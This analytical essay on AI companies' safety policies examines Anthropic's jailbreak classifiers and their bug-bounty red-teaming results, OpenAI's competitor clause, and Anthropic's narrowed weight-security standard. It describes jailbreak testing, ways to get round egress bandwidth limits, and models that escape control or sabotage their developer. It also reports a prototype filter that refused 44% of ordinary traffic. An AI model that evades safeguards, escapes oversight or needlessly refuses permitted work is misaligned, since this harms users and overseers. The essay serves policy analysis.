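Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for finding security flaws. They invited 405 people, of whom 183 actively took part. Each participant received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that got answers to all of them. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. The researchers estimated from usage logs and participants' reports that the testers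 spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody submitted a method that worked on all ten questions.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product. The team then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted subjects and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that the new filters cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by a statistically insignificant 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Running the model took 23.7% more computing power.

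These results came from two different systems, and people had attacked only the one that was too strict to use. The practical one had faced only automated tests until February 2025, when Anthropic opened it to a week-long public challenge. In the challenge, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The filters held for five days. Four participants then got through all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's safeguards report, each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and their average was 50. The challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack, because an automated grader told participants whether the answers they obtained were good enough and Anthropic did not fix flaws as they appeared.

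Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He argued that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The first test partly supports him, since nine reports included answers to more than six of the ten questions in at least half the detail. Sharma and colleagues had already responded to this kind of concern, arguing that a novice building a weapon needs reliable help with a long series of steps and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. That calculation assumes the steps are independent, which is doubtful because a method that works on one question is more likely to work on the next.

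Anthropic also had to decide how strong a defence its policy required, since the October 2024 version set no threshold. In the safeguards report, it interpreted the standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely routes to a weapon. It acknowledged that stricter readings were possible but rejected them as out of proportion to their benefits. It expected effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than about one day in every five to ten.

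Four people succeeded in the public challenge after dozens of hours. The answers they obtained usually had less detail than an unguarded model's, but the result would still have been hard to count as a pass under the 2023 policy's test by expert attackers. Anthropic released a later version of the filters in May. In an automated test on attacks that had succeeded in an earlier bounty, this version blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for the prototype. But testers had also found a few potentially effective jailbreaks in the newer filters, which Anthropic said it could fix. The research had made attacks much harder, but Anthropic no longer had to meet its original test because it had loosened the policy's wording in October 2024.

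### Cheaper and stronger versions

Anthropic kept working on the filters after the May launch. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports three successive changes. The first replaced the original system, which judged questions and answers separately, with a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. This was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. The second change added a small classifier that uses little compute and passes only about a tenth of conversations on to the larger one.

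Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation and makes different mistakes from the larger classifier, so the two work better together than either does alone. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage.

The table gives computation as a share of what the original two-classifier design used. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

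| Version | Computing cost | Serious flaws found | Attempts by testers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the drop in computing overhead. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% for the final version, down from 23.7% a year earlier. The gain in robustness from the last step is less certain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak. At the previous version's rate, they would have found about two serious flaws in the same number of attempts, so the difference could be due to chance. Results from a reward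 scheme can also make a defence look stronger than it is. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version without the probe, but experts working outside the scheme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Karnofsky's claim

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, has argued most directly that it caused this work. He wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to these jailbreaks without something very much like the RSP. In his account, researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy.

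He put even more weight on the work that followed the research. Engineers had to build the filters into Anthropic's products and keep them running cheaply. Other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless questions had been blocked, and decide which customers to exempt. The companies that sell access to Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Many of the people involved had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments concerned. The safeguards report added pressure too, because when someone proposed weakening a filter, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

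Karnofsky was much less sure that the researchers had spent their time better than they would have otherwise, though he liked that the project was fairly quick and produced something useful. He also wondered whether strong protection on a few subjects was worth more than moderate protection on many. Companies direct their effort towards what a published requirement specifies, so they can carry out the work well and still have chosen the wrong project. He concluded that such requirements work best when the target is ambitious but achievable, as this one turned out to be. He thought the higher levels implied security against the most capable states, which he considered out of reach in the time available without a pause or something close to one.

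He was well placed to know, but he was not independent. He advised the Responsible Scaling Officer, helped write the safeguards report, and was defending a new version of the policy when he made the claim. He may not have been present when the researchers chose the project, because he started advising Anthropic on the policy about a year after its publication in September 2023, and the first reward scheme also ran in 2024.

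Earlier documents support him. In January 2025, before any dispute about removing the promise, Sharma and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they had done the work "as part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commitments". The next month, Anthropic said it hoped the filters would let it release models that had crossed the policy's weapons threshold. The filters' scope also supports his account. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explained that they would at first cover only biological weapons, part of the category named in that threshold. A company concerned mainly with its public image would probably have started with harms that more of its users encounter.

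The timing of the filters' deployment is better evidence that Anthropic's policy got them into use than that it led to their invention. Anthropic had a practical version by early February 2025. Later that month it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under its ordinary ASL-2 protections because it judged the model to be far enough below the threshold. It activated the stronger protections in May with Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it could not rule out needing them, and said it might remove them if further tests put the model below the threshold. The filters cost money and annoyed some customers, which gave the company a reason to do without them for as long as its policy allowed.

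### OpenAI's filters came first

OpenAI had no requirement like Anthropic's but was slightly faster, which is evidence against Anthropic's policy being the decisive cause. OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models on 16 April 2025 (OpenAI system card, 2025), five weeks before Claude Opus 4. The technology site Nerds Chalk reported at the time that a new monitor on both models had blocked 98.7% of risky biological and chemical prompts in tests. That figure is little help in judging which company had the better defence, because the two used different tests.

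OpenAI's own rules did not yet require the monitor. OpenAI had found that neither model reached High, the level at which its framework called for a formal report on safeguards, but wrote that it had "deployed significant mitigations". OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published that June, confirmed that the company was already blocking unsafe answers on models below High, including o3.

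Two rivals began using similar filters within weeks of each other. This suggests a shared cause, such as the rapid improvement of their models in biology, and weakens any claim that the defences depended on Anthropic's policy in particular. Copying may have played some part, since Anthropic had published its method in January, but Cunningham and colleagues describe a different design at OpenAI, where the first stage checks whether a conversation is about a sensitive subject rather than whether it looks like a jailbreak.

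But OpenAI also had a deadline. It had promised not to release a model that reached High until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risks. In April it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and that it was investing more in safeguards to prepare. By June it reported that running the filters early had helped it improve them and fix problems in its human reviews. A company facing a conditional ban on its next product would behave in much the same way. OpenAI's record therefore fits Karnofsky's claim as he worded it, since he credited something very much like the RSP, which also describes OpenAI's framework.

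A developer with no such rule would make a better comparison. Google DeepMind has its own safety framework, so the date of its first comparable filters would help only if we also knew what that framework required at the time.

### Other reasons to build the filters

The researchers may have wanted to solve the problem anyway. Attacks of this general kind on AI systems had been public for more than ten years, and Anthropic knew of no fully robust system in use, so a working defence would have attracted an ambitious researcher. Anthropic's researchers had also published on jailbreaks before, and the method borrowed from Constitutional AI, the company's earlier technique for training models with written principles. Some version of the paper might well have appeared without the RSP. Personal interest is a weaker explanation for the months of engineering and customer support that followed.

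Both companies also had reputations to protect. A terrorist attack planned with a chatbot's help would be ruinous for its developer, and Anthropic gained publicity by inviting the public to try to break its system. OpenAI also saw a market, writing in June that safety and security were "increasingly indispensable services and sectors" that would pay off for investors. These motives would have existed without a framework, but they do not readily explain why Anthropic waited until May to activate the filters, since a disaster would have been just as damaging in March.

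Ordinary commercial interest is harder to separate from the promise. Filters that raise computing costs by almost a quarter and turn away some paying customers are a poor investment unless the company needs them to sell its next model. Anthropic had described this incentive in 2023. A similar incentive may explain why it later reduced the filters' cost. Each reduction saved the company money as long as the policy required filters, whereas if they had been optional, it could have saved more by switching them off.

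### Evidence that would separate the causes

The most useful evidence would be Anthropic's planning records from 2023 and 2024. They could show when the company assigned people to the classifiers, what those people would otherwise have worked on, and whether managers cited the ASL-3 standard at the time. A rise in staffing when forecasts put a model near the threshold would suggest that the deadline prompted the work, while steady staffing since before September 2023 would suggest that it came from the researchers' own interests.

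Outsiders could get some evidence of whether the requirement drove Anthropic's work on defences by comparing its filters for different subjects. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its ASL-3 threshold but kept biological and chemical weapons, so only the weapons still had a required defence. The company had the same researchers, customers and concern for its reputation in both areas. If its filters against cyberattacks lagged well behind those against weapons while the dangers were comparable, the requirement probably made the difference. If they improved just as quickly, the company's other motives were enough.

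Anthropic removed the promise to pause in February 2026, which began a further test. Some related work continued, and the company finished an automated red-teaming project that October. But keeping an existing filter is cheaper than building one, especially when it adds only about 1% to computing costs. The better test is whether Anthropic now builds an expensive new defence against a danger it has no defence for, when doing so would delay a release.

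## April 2025: OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards to rivals

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. The next day, it released o3 and o4-mini with new biological and chemical filters that its rules did not yet require. A short passage on marginal risk in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor releases a model without comparable ones. Under the 2023 rules, release had depended only on the model's own score.

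### The competitor clause

OpenAI can use the clause if another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability in a field that OpenAI tracks, without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. It reasons that such a model could make the world so much more dangerous that OpenAI's own safeguards would do less to reduce the risk. It may then adjust its requirements in that field on four conditions:

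- It must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

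OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that releases such a model. The framework's full text also covers a rival that builds one without releasing it, although a model kept inside a company is no use to outside attackers unless somebody steals it. OpenAI's trigger is still stricter in one way than Anthropic's from six months earlier, because Anthropic's also covered a rival that was only about to cross a threshold.

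*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in *Fortune*, reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This overstates the clause, which also requires that the rival's safeguards be worse and lets OpenAI relax its own only as far as the other conditions allow.

OpenAI did not name anyone to check those conditions, so its general decision process applies. As in 2023, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. No outsider has to agree that the rival's safeguards are worse, or that the overall risk has barely changed. Outsiders could dispute those judgements only afterwards, using whatever information OpenAI shared.

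As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of OpenAI using the clause. In September 2026, when OpenAI was preparing to release its first model rated Critical, *Path to Astra* (2026) justified the release by the strength of OpenAI's own safeguards and did not cite rivals' actions. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any use of the clause, so the lack of a record is fairly good evidence that it has not used it.

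It is weaker evidence that rivals have had no influence on its safeguards. OpenAI requires its Safety Advisory Group to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever the group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, along with any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. This is a routine step, and the four conditions do not apply to it. The group could decide that a weaker filter is sufficient because a rival's model is already available with a poor one, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had lowered anything. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it may summarise or redact it.

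### Two thresholds in place of four scores

In version 2, OpenAI kept only the top two of its four risk levels, High and Critical, saying the lower two had played no practical part in its work. It also stopped scoring models with their safeguards in place because it had concluded that rerunning the same capability tests on a safeguarded model was a "flawed approach". It now measures the capabilities of a model that rarely refuses, then asks the Safety Advisory Group whether the planned safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

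Goldman and Kahn contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release anything above "medium risk". The 2023 limit applied to the risk score with safeguards in place, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. But outsiders could compare that score with the limit, whereas now they have only the group's opinion that the safeguards are sufficient.

The table sets out the thresholds and what OpenAI requires at High.

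| Field | A model is High if it can... | Required at High | A model is Critical if it can... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Give people with basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Security controls; misuse safeguards before outside release | Help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
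| Cyberattacks | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Security controls; misuse safeguards before outside release; safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
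| AI self-improvement | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls | Fully automate AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace |

If a model reaches Critical in any of the three fields, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It must then have sufficient safeguards during development as well as at release. The revision kept the promise to pause and stated it more plainly. But OpenAI had not yet written the Critical standard and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, much as Anthropic had once put off defining ASL-4.

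OpenAI also made it harder for a model to count as Critical for weapons. Under the 2023 version, a model that would let anyone create a known threat was Critical, and OpenAI could not have developed it further. Version 2 drops this criterion, so the same model would only be High, and OpenAI could keep developing it and could release it with safeguards. The change log does not mention the removal.

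The standard for safeguards at High is also loose. OpenAI lists examples of possible evidence, such as attacks by hired experts, rewards for public jailbreaks and the time it takes to fix a new one, but does not say what results would pass. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on LessWrong, calls the High standard "super vague". It says the general direction of the misuse safeguards is good, but that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough and that nobody could judge the strength of OpenAI's security from the principles listed. This vagueness weakens the competitor clause as a check on OpenAI. The company has to announce that it is lowering a requirement, but it could accept weaker protection under a requirement this vague without using the clause.

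### Persuasion and fine-tuned models

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework. It now tracks a danger only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It said it would instead rely on rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons, along with a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help, to a list of research subjects that have no capability thresholds of their own.

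In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the argument about persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society would have to deal with much of the problem but denied that this excused OpenAI. The framework's first version had set a critical threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief, and a model that persuasive would be hard to dismiss as an ordinary misuse problem. But an AI safety researcher whom Goldman and Kahn quoted anonymously thought it was reasonable to handle the risk through terms of service, because developers find persuasion difficult to test before release.

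In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It lists harmful manipulation among the risks it covers, but describes the company's approach as exploratory and still favours monitoring after release. It contains no competitor clause. The clause remained in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as still "the foundation" of how it managed the most serious risks.

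Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed another omission. He wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models given extra training for a particular purpose. The text largely supports his claim. In a footnote, OpenAI says that a model fine-tuned from one below High will ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have risen significantly. For tests of what an attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI suggests fine-tuning the model only if it plans to release the weights.

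"Quietly" is fair too, since fine-tuned models do not appear in any of the twelve items in the change log. The exemption does not cover models derived from one that has reached High, and OpenAI must reassess a model if it makes a significant change, such as letting customers fine-tune it. The exemption's weakness is that a company may have no reason to suspect a new ability until it tests for it.

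### The marginal-risk argument

The competitor clause depends on comparing a world in which a company's model is the only dangerous one with a world in which a rival has already released another. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic biological attack in a given year is 1% without help from AI. The table shows how that chance might change once the company releases its model. All figures are invented.

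| Situation | Company keeps strong safeguards | Company weakens them | Added by weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other dangerous model exists | 1.2% | 3.0% | 1.8 points |
| A rival's equally capable model is available without safeguards | 5.0% | 5.2% | 0.2 points |

In the second case, the rival's model already gives attackers most of what they want, so few of them will bother to defeat the company's filters. Removing some of the filters therefore changes little. The absolute risk is 5.2%, but the marginal risk from weakening the safeguards is only 0.2 points. Strong filters also use computing power and turn away some legitimate biologists. If the figures were right, the company would be accepting these considerable drawbacks for very little safety.

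The argument is sound if its assumptions hold, but the clause does not guarantee that they will. One assumption is that the two models are equally capable. OpenAI's trigger requires only that the rival's model has reached High or Critical, and the High range runs from a model that gives a novice meaningful help to one just short of inventing new threats. If OpenAI's model were near the top of that range and the rival's near the bottom, attackers would have good reason to prefer OpenAI's. Only the condition on overall risk could then stop OpenAI from lowering its safeguards.

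The argument is also much stronger for misuse than for misbehaviour by the models themselves. An attacker who has one unguarded model gains little from a second. But a model that escapes its developer's control adds to the danger from any other such model, and a rival's carelessness doesn't make it safer. OpenAI's clause nonetheless covers every tracked field, including AI self-improvement, where OpenAI was partly concerned about losing control of the system.

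Finally, the comparison ignores that the rival may respond to what the company does. A company that keeps strong safeguards shows that a commercial product can have them, which helps anyone trying to persuade the rival to adopt similar safeguards or a government to require them. Once the company relaxes its safeguards, the rival can defend weaker ones as normal for the industry.

### How the baseline can fall

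The problem gets worse when several companies reason this way at once. Suppose companies A, B and C each have a clause like OpenAI's, while D has no such policy. The next table shows the share of dangerous requests that each company blocks, again with invented figures.

| Stage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| A, B and C adjust to D | 55% | 55% | 55% | 50% |
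| D releases a new model with weaker filters | 55% | 55% | 55% | 20% |
| A, B and C adjust again | 25% | 25% | 25% | 20% |

A has gone from blocking 95% of dangerous requests to 25%, while remaining more protective than D throughout. If each of the six adjustments added 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, each company could call its own step too small to be meaningful. Together, they would have added 1.2 points, more than the entire risk before AI.

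OpenAI wrote the fourth condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Under the same clause, D could not have weakened its filters first, because it would have had no less careful rival to point to. If every company in a group obeyed the condition, none could use the clause to lower its safeguards below those of the group's least careful member. But they could all lower them nearly to that level, and a single company outside the group with weaker safeguards could then lead them to go lower. Anthropic's clause had no such condition.

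The condition on overall risk could stop the decline in safeguards sooner, but only if OpenAI counted its rivals' adjustments along with its own and measured them all from the original level of safety. OpenAI did not say which starting point it would use, or how large an increase in risk it would consider meaningful. If OpenAI measured each change only against the level of risk just before that change, it would miss the cumulative increase.

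Having to confirm what a rival has done prevents OpenAI from acting on rumour, though this requirement would be easy to meet if someone published the weights of a High model, since anyone could then run it without filters. Publicly acknowledging the change could embarrass OpenAI, and it would warn regulators and other developers that standards were falling. But OpenAI did not promise advance notice, so critics might learn of the change only once the weaker safeguards were in use.

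The clause also doesn't provide for raising the safeguards again. If D repaired its filters, the reason for A's adjustment would disappear, but a clause like OpenAI's would not require A to reverse it. OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year and could restore a requirement then, but it did not commit to doing so.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google makes the same comparison in its ordinary rules, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). When deciding whether to release a model that could be misused, Google considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are similarly capable and have few protections, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This version of the framework, 3.1, was published on 17 April 2026 and covers the models of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

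Google recommends a level of security for each threshold but can accept less, for example when its protection matches or exceeds what other developers give to models with similar abilities. Google needs only to match its competitors, whereas OpenAI would have to stay more protective than the rival. Google also doesn't promise to announce that it has relied on the comparison. Google's wording is closer to OpenAI's routine review of other deployments than to OpenAI's competitor clause.

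Google's stated reason is that some protections lose much of their value to society unless all the relevant developers adopt them. That is a good argument for a common rule, but a weaker one for letting each company decide how much protection is worthwhile until such a rule exists. Google sets one limit that OpenAI's clause lacks. For models that could speed up AI research or misbehave, it does not list rivals' models among the considerations for deployment safeguards, although it still allows the comparison for security.

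OpenAI credited Meta's framework of the time as a partial source for its five criteria for choosing which dangers to track. One criterion is that a danger must be new compared with existing tools, so a company using it considers marginal risk before it sets any safeguards. OpenAI fixed the comparison at roughly the tools of 2021, so a rival's newer model would not by itself remove a danger from the list. Meta replaced its framework on 8 April 2026 with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

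### OpenAI's case and its critics

OpenAI presented the revision as a tightening, with "stronger requirements" for showing that safeguards work and a new Safeguards Report for each dangerous model. It had found that none of its models was yet capable enough to pose severe risks, even without safeguards, but it expected that to change soon. It stressed the conditions for adjusting its safeguards to rivals more than the permission to do so.

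There is a reasonable case for writing such a clause down. A company can always amend a voluntary policy, so a competitor with weaker safeguards would put pressure on OpenAI with or without the clause. Conditions set beforehand would at least require OpenAI to admit what it was doing and explain why the risk was tolerable. OpenAI also wrote them before it had classed any model as High, when it had less to gain from loosening them.

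But the clause weakens the incentive that the 2023 promise was supposed to create. A company whose safeguards are late may now be able to lower its requirements if a competitor behaves badly, which becomes more likely as more developers get near the frontier. A manager deciding whether to pay for an expensive defence could reasonably ask whether the company would still need it by the time it was ready. Nothing on the public record shows OpenAI reasoning like this, and its investment in filters that spring suggests otherwise.

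Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that none of the company's safety promises was "carved in stone". Neither discussed the four conditions in his published remarks. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights campaign group, welcomed companies' openness about their methods but found it troubling that risks might lose priority just as AI systems were "inching up" on them.

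Despite his complaint about fine-tuned models, Adler was "overall happy" to see the update and pointed out that nobody had strictly required OpenAI to write it. Other specialists praised the update's clearer categories and its attention to models that evade their safeguards.

The most systematic criticism came that September from Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025). In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, they rated how strongly each provision pushed the people it addressed, on a scale from allowing an action, through encouraging and requesting it, to demanding it. They found that OpenAI requested tests for a small minority of the 24 kinds of AI risk in an MIT catalogue and demanded tests for none. They also concluded that the chief executive could release models even more dangerous than the framework normally permitted, especially if other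 developers did so.

That result is partly due to the method. The researchers reasoned that the framework could not require anything because it was "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but that is true of every voluntary policy, including the 2023 version. They also quoted the competitor clause without the words about comparable safeguards, which makes it seem that a rival's dangerous model alone would trigger it.

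More usefully, Coggins and colleagues showed that OpenAI's chief executive chooses the safety advisers, decides what resources the work receives, and may reject the advisers' recommendations or do without them. They added that the chief executive helped lead the board committee meant to oversee these decisions, but their source was a 2024 announcement that may have been out of date. Even with a fully independent committee, the framework says only that the board "may" reverse a decision. The chief executive, who has the most to lose from a delayed release, would still judge whether a rival's conduct justified weaker safeguards.

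## May 2025: Anthropic narrows its security standard days before a launch

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, loosened one of the company's security requirements. It changed a single footnote, about which employees the ASL-3 security standard had to stop from stealing a model's weights. A month earlier, OpenAI had given itself permission to adjust its safeguards to those of rivals, but Anthropic did not mention rivals when it made its change. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

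Only a delay in meeting the security standard could stop training, so security mattered more to the promise to pause than the jailbreak filters did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) states that training could continue if the company met the security standard, whether or not it had met the deployment standard.

### Why Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3

Under a rule Anthropic adopted in October 2024, a model needed ASL-3 protections unless staff could show that it was well below every threshold. Suppose a model scores 60 on a test where 80 would mean real danger, and the testers think better prompting could add 5 to 25 points. ASL-3 applies because staff can't rule out that the model is dangerous, even though nobody has shown that it is. Anthropic expected that this kind of uncertainty might last for "a substantial period".

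Claude Opus 4 was such a case. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic had decided to put stronger protections on its next frontier model even if it had not yet found them necessary. Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks for weapons work, including tests of how well it could help someone acquire a virus. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, improved less, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold.

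The Obsolete newsletter article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, as saying that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that Anthropic's "modeling suggests that this might be possible".

Anthropic called the stronger protections a precaution, but it acknowledged in its launch announcement that its policy required them for any model whose danger it could not rule out. It therefore matters how the security standard was worded on the day Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the danger.

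### Which employees the standard covered

The amendment left the rules on outside attackers alone. The table compares the standard before and after it.

| Possible thief | From October 2024 | From 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal gangs, terrorists, activist hackers and corporate spies | In scope | In scope |
| States using broad, untargeted methods | In scope | In scope |
| States that specifically target Anthropic | Out of scope | Out of scope |
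| Employees without access to systems that process model weights | In scope, unless highly sophisticated and working for a state | In scope, unless working for a state |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | In scope, unless highly sophisticated and working for a state | Out of scope |

Anthropic calls an employee a "sophisticated" insider if they have standing access to systems that process the model weights, or can request temporary access. It calls other employees "basic" insiders. The label "sophisticated" is misleading because an employee needs no particular skill to qualify. After the change, the standard no longer covered an engineer with access who decided alone to copy a model and sell it.

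Anthropic called this a "minor revision". How minor it was depends on how many people have access to "systems that process model weights", but Anthropic neither defined that phrase nor gave a number. The day after the launch, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, guessed that it covered everyone who could work on the weights except through a tightly restricted interface. That could be a large share of the technical staff.

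Greenblatt also doubted that Anthropic could exclude these people from its security standard and still be well protected against organised criminals, as it continued to promise. Criminals commonly break in by taking over an employee's account, so a defence that stops a gang with an engineer's stolen password will also stop some of what the engineer could do. Either Anthropic still needed most of the protection it had just made optional, or it would fall short against the criminals. A real engineer can still do more than a criminal with a stolen password, because the engineer knows the systems, can walk into the office and can talk a colleague into approving a request.

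### What Anthropic built

Anthropic still did a good deal of security work to meet the standard, and reported more than 100 new controls. Staff computers would run only approved software, and changes to the most sensitive code needed extra review. Anyone who wanted access to model weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. A thief who took over one account would therefore usually need to deceive a second person or take over their account too.

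Anthropic considered most of these measures established practice at security-conscious organisations. It singled out egress bandwidth controls as more unusual and experimental. These controls limited how fast data could leave the computing environments that held the weights.

Limits on outbound bandwidth make a model's weights slow to steal because the files are so large. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Over a connection that carries ten billion bits a second, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes, perhaps before anyone looked at an alert. At ten million bits a second, the same theft would take more than nine days. The model's answers to customers take up far less space, so a low limit can block a bulk copy while letting much ordinary traffic through. A large transfer also stands out from that traffic, and security staff can cut it off.

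A patient thief could get around a limit on network traffic by copying the weights slowly or splitting them across several routes, so the company has to monitor the total amount of data leaving as well as the speed. The limit also wouldn't stop someone from carrying out a disk. In May 2025 Anthropic described its controls as preliminary. It expected to eventually set the limits low enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected. It thought it might one day have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

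Anthropic wrote that building the limits had been "a forcing function", because staff had to find out where data was leaving the company's systems before they could restrict it. That knowledge also helped them detect intruders.

In the launch report, Anthropic counted 5.2% of its employees as working on security or related jobs, near the bottom of its expected range and down from about 8% a year earlier, though it may have counted differently in the two years. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do, so some staff or systems could still get around the new rules.

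### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic justified the amendment in the policy's change log, arguing separately for each threshold that required ASL-3 security. For biological and other weapons, it was concerned that large numbers of people would get an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft, and it argued that the "relatively small number of employees" able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. For AI that could replace an entry-level researcher, it was concerned about a model sabotaging the company from within, which does not generally depend on theft.

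The argument about weapons is partly reasonable. A jailbreak posted online is an easier way to get a dangerous answer than stealing closely watched model weights, and an engineer who can steal weights has little in common with the amateur bomb-maker whom the threshold describes. But the small number of possible thieves affects only the likelihood of theft. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, whereas a single thief who published the weights would permanently give everyone an unguarded copy. Anthropic explained in the launch report that stolen weights would give attackers the lasting, unrestricted access on which its weapons scenarios depended.

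Greenblatt also pointed out that a competitor or criminal with no interest in weapons might steal a model because it was valuable, and that the weights might then spread from one holder to the next. This danger grows as models become more valuable and people find better ways to use the ones they have. He still had some sympathy for Anthropic's view that security was not very important at the weapons threshold.

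He was much more critical of the argument about AI research. A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job is also fast and cheap to run, and may be far better than people at some parts of the work. He guessed that a model just over the threshold would make AI research go about 1.5 times as fast. A careless or hostile developer that stole the model could catch up with Anthropic or overtake it. Anthropic's reply about sabotage did not address this danger.

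The gap between thresholds makes the problem worse. ASL-3 security has to be good enough for every model from the first that needs it until ASL-4 security applies. For AI research, Anthropic required ASL-4 security, designed to withstand theft by states, only when a model could dramatically accelerate progress. Greenblatt thought this might mean research going about five times as fast, with a further delay while Anthropic measured the speedup. Until then, the standard would not require protection against states that targeted Anthropic or any employee who could reach the weights. He suggested requiring ASL-4 security at the lower threshold instead.

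### Had Anthropic already broken its policy?

Greenblatt's most serious charge was about timing. He welcomed the new protections but objected to Anthropic "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" to meet it. He asked why the company would change the standard if its security already met the old one. He suspected that when Anthropic found it could not rule out the danger from Opus 4, its security met only the weaker standard, in which case it might have been in breach of its policy until 14 May.

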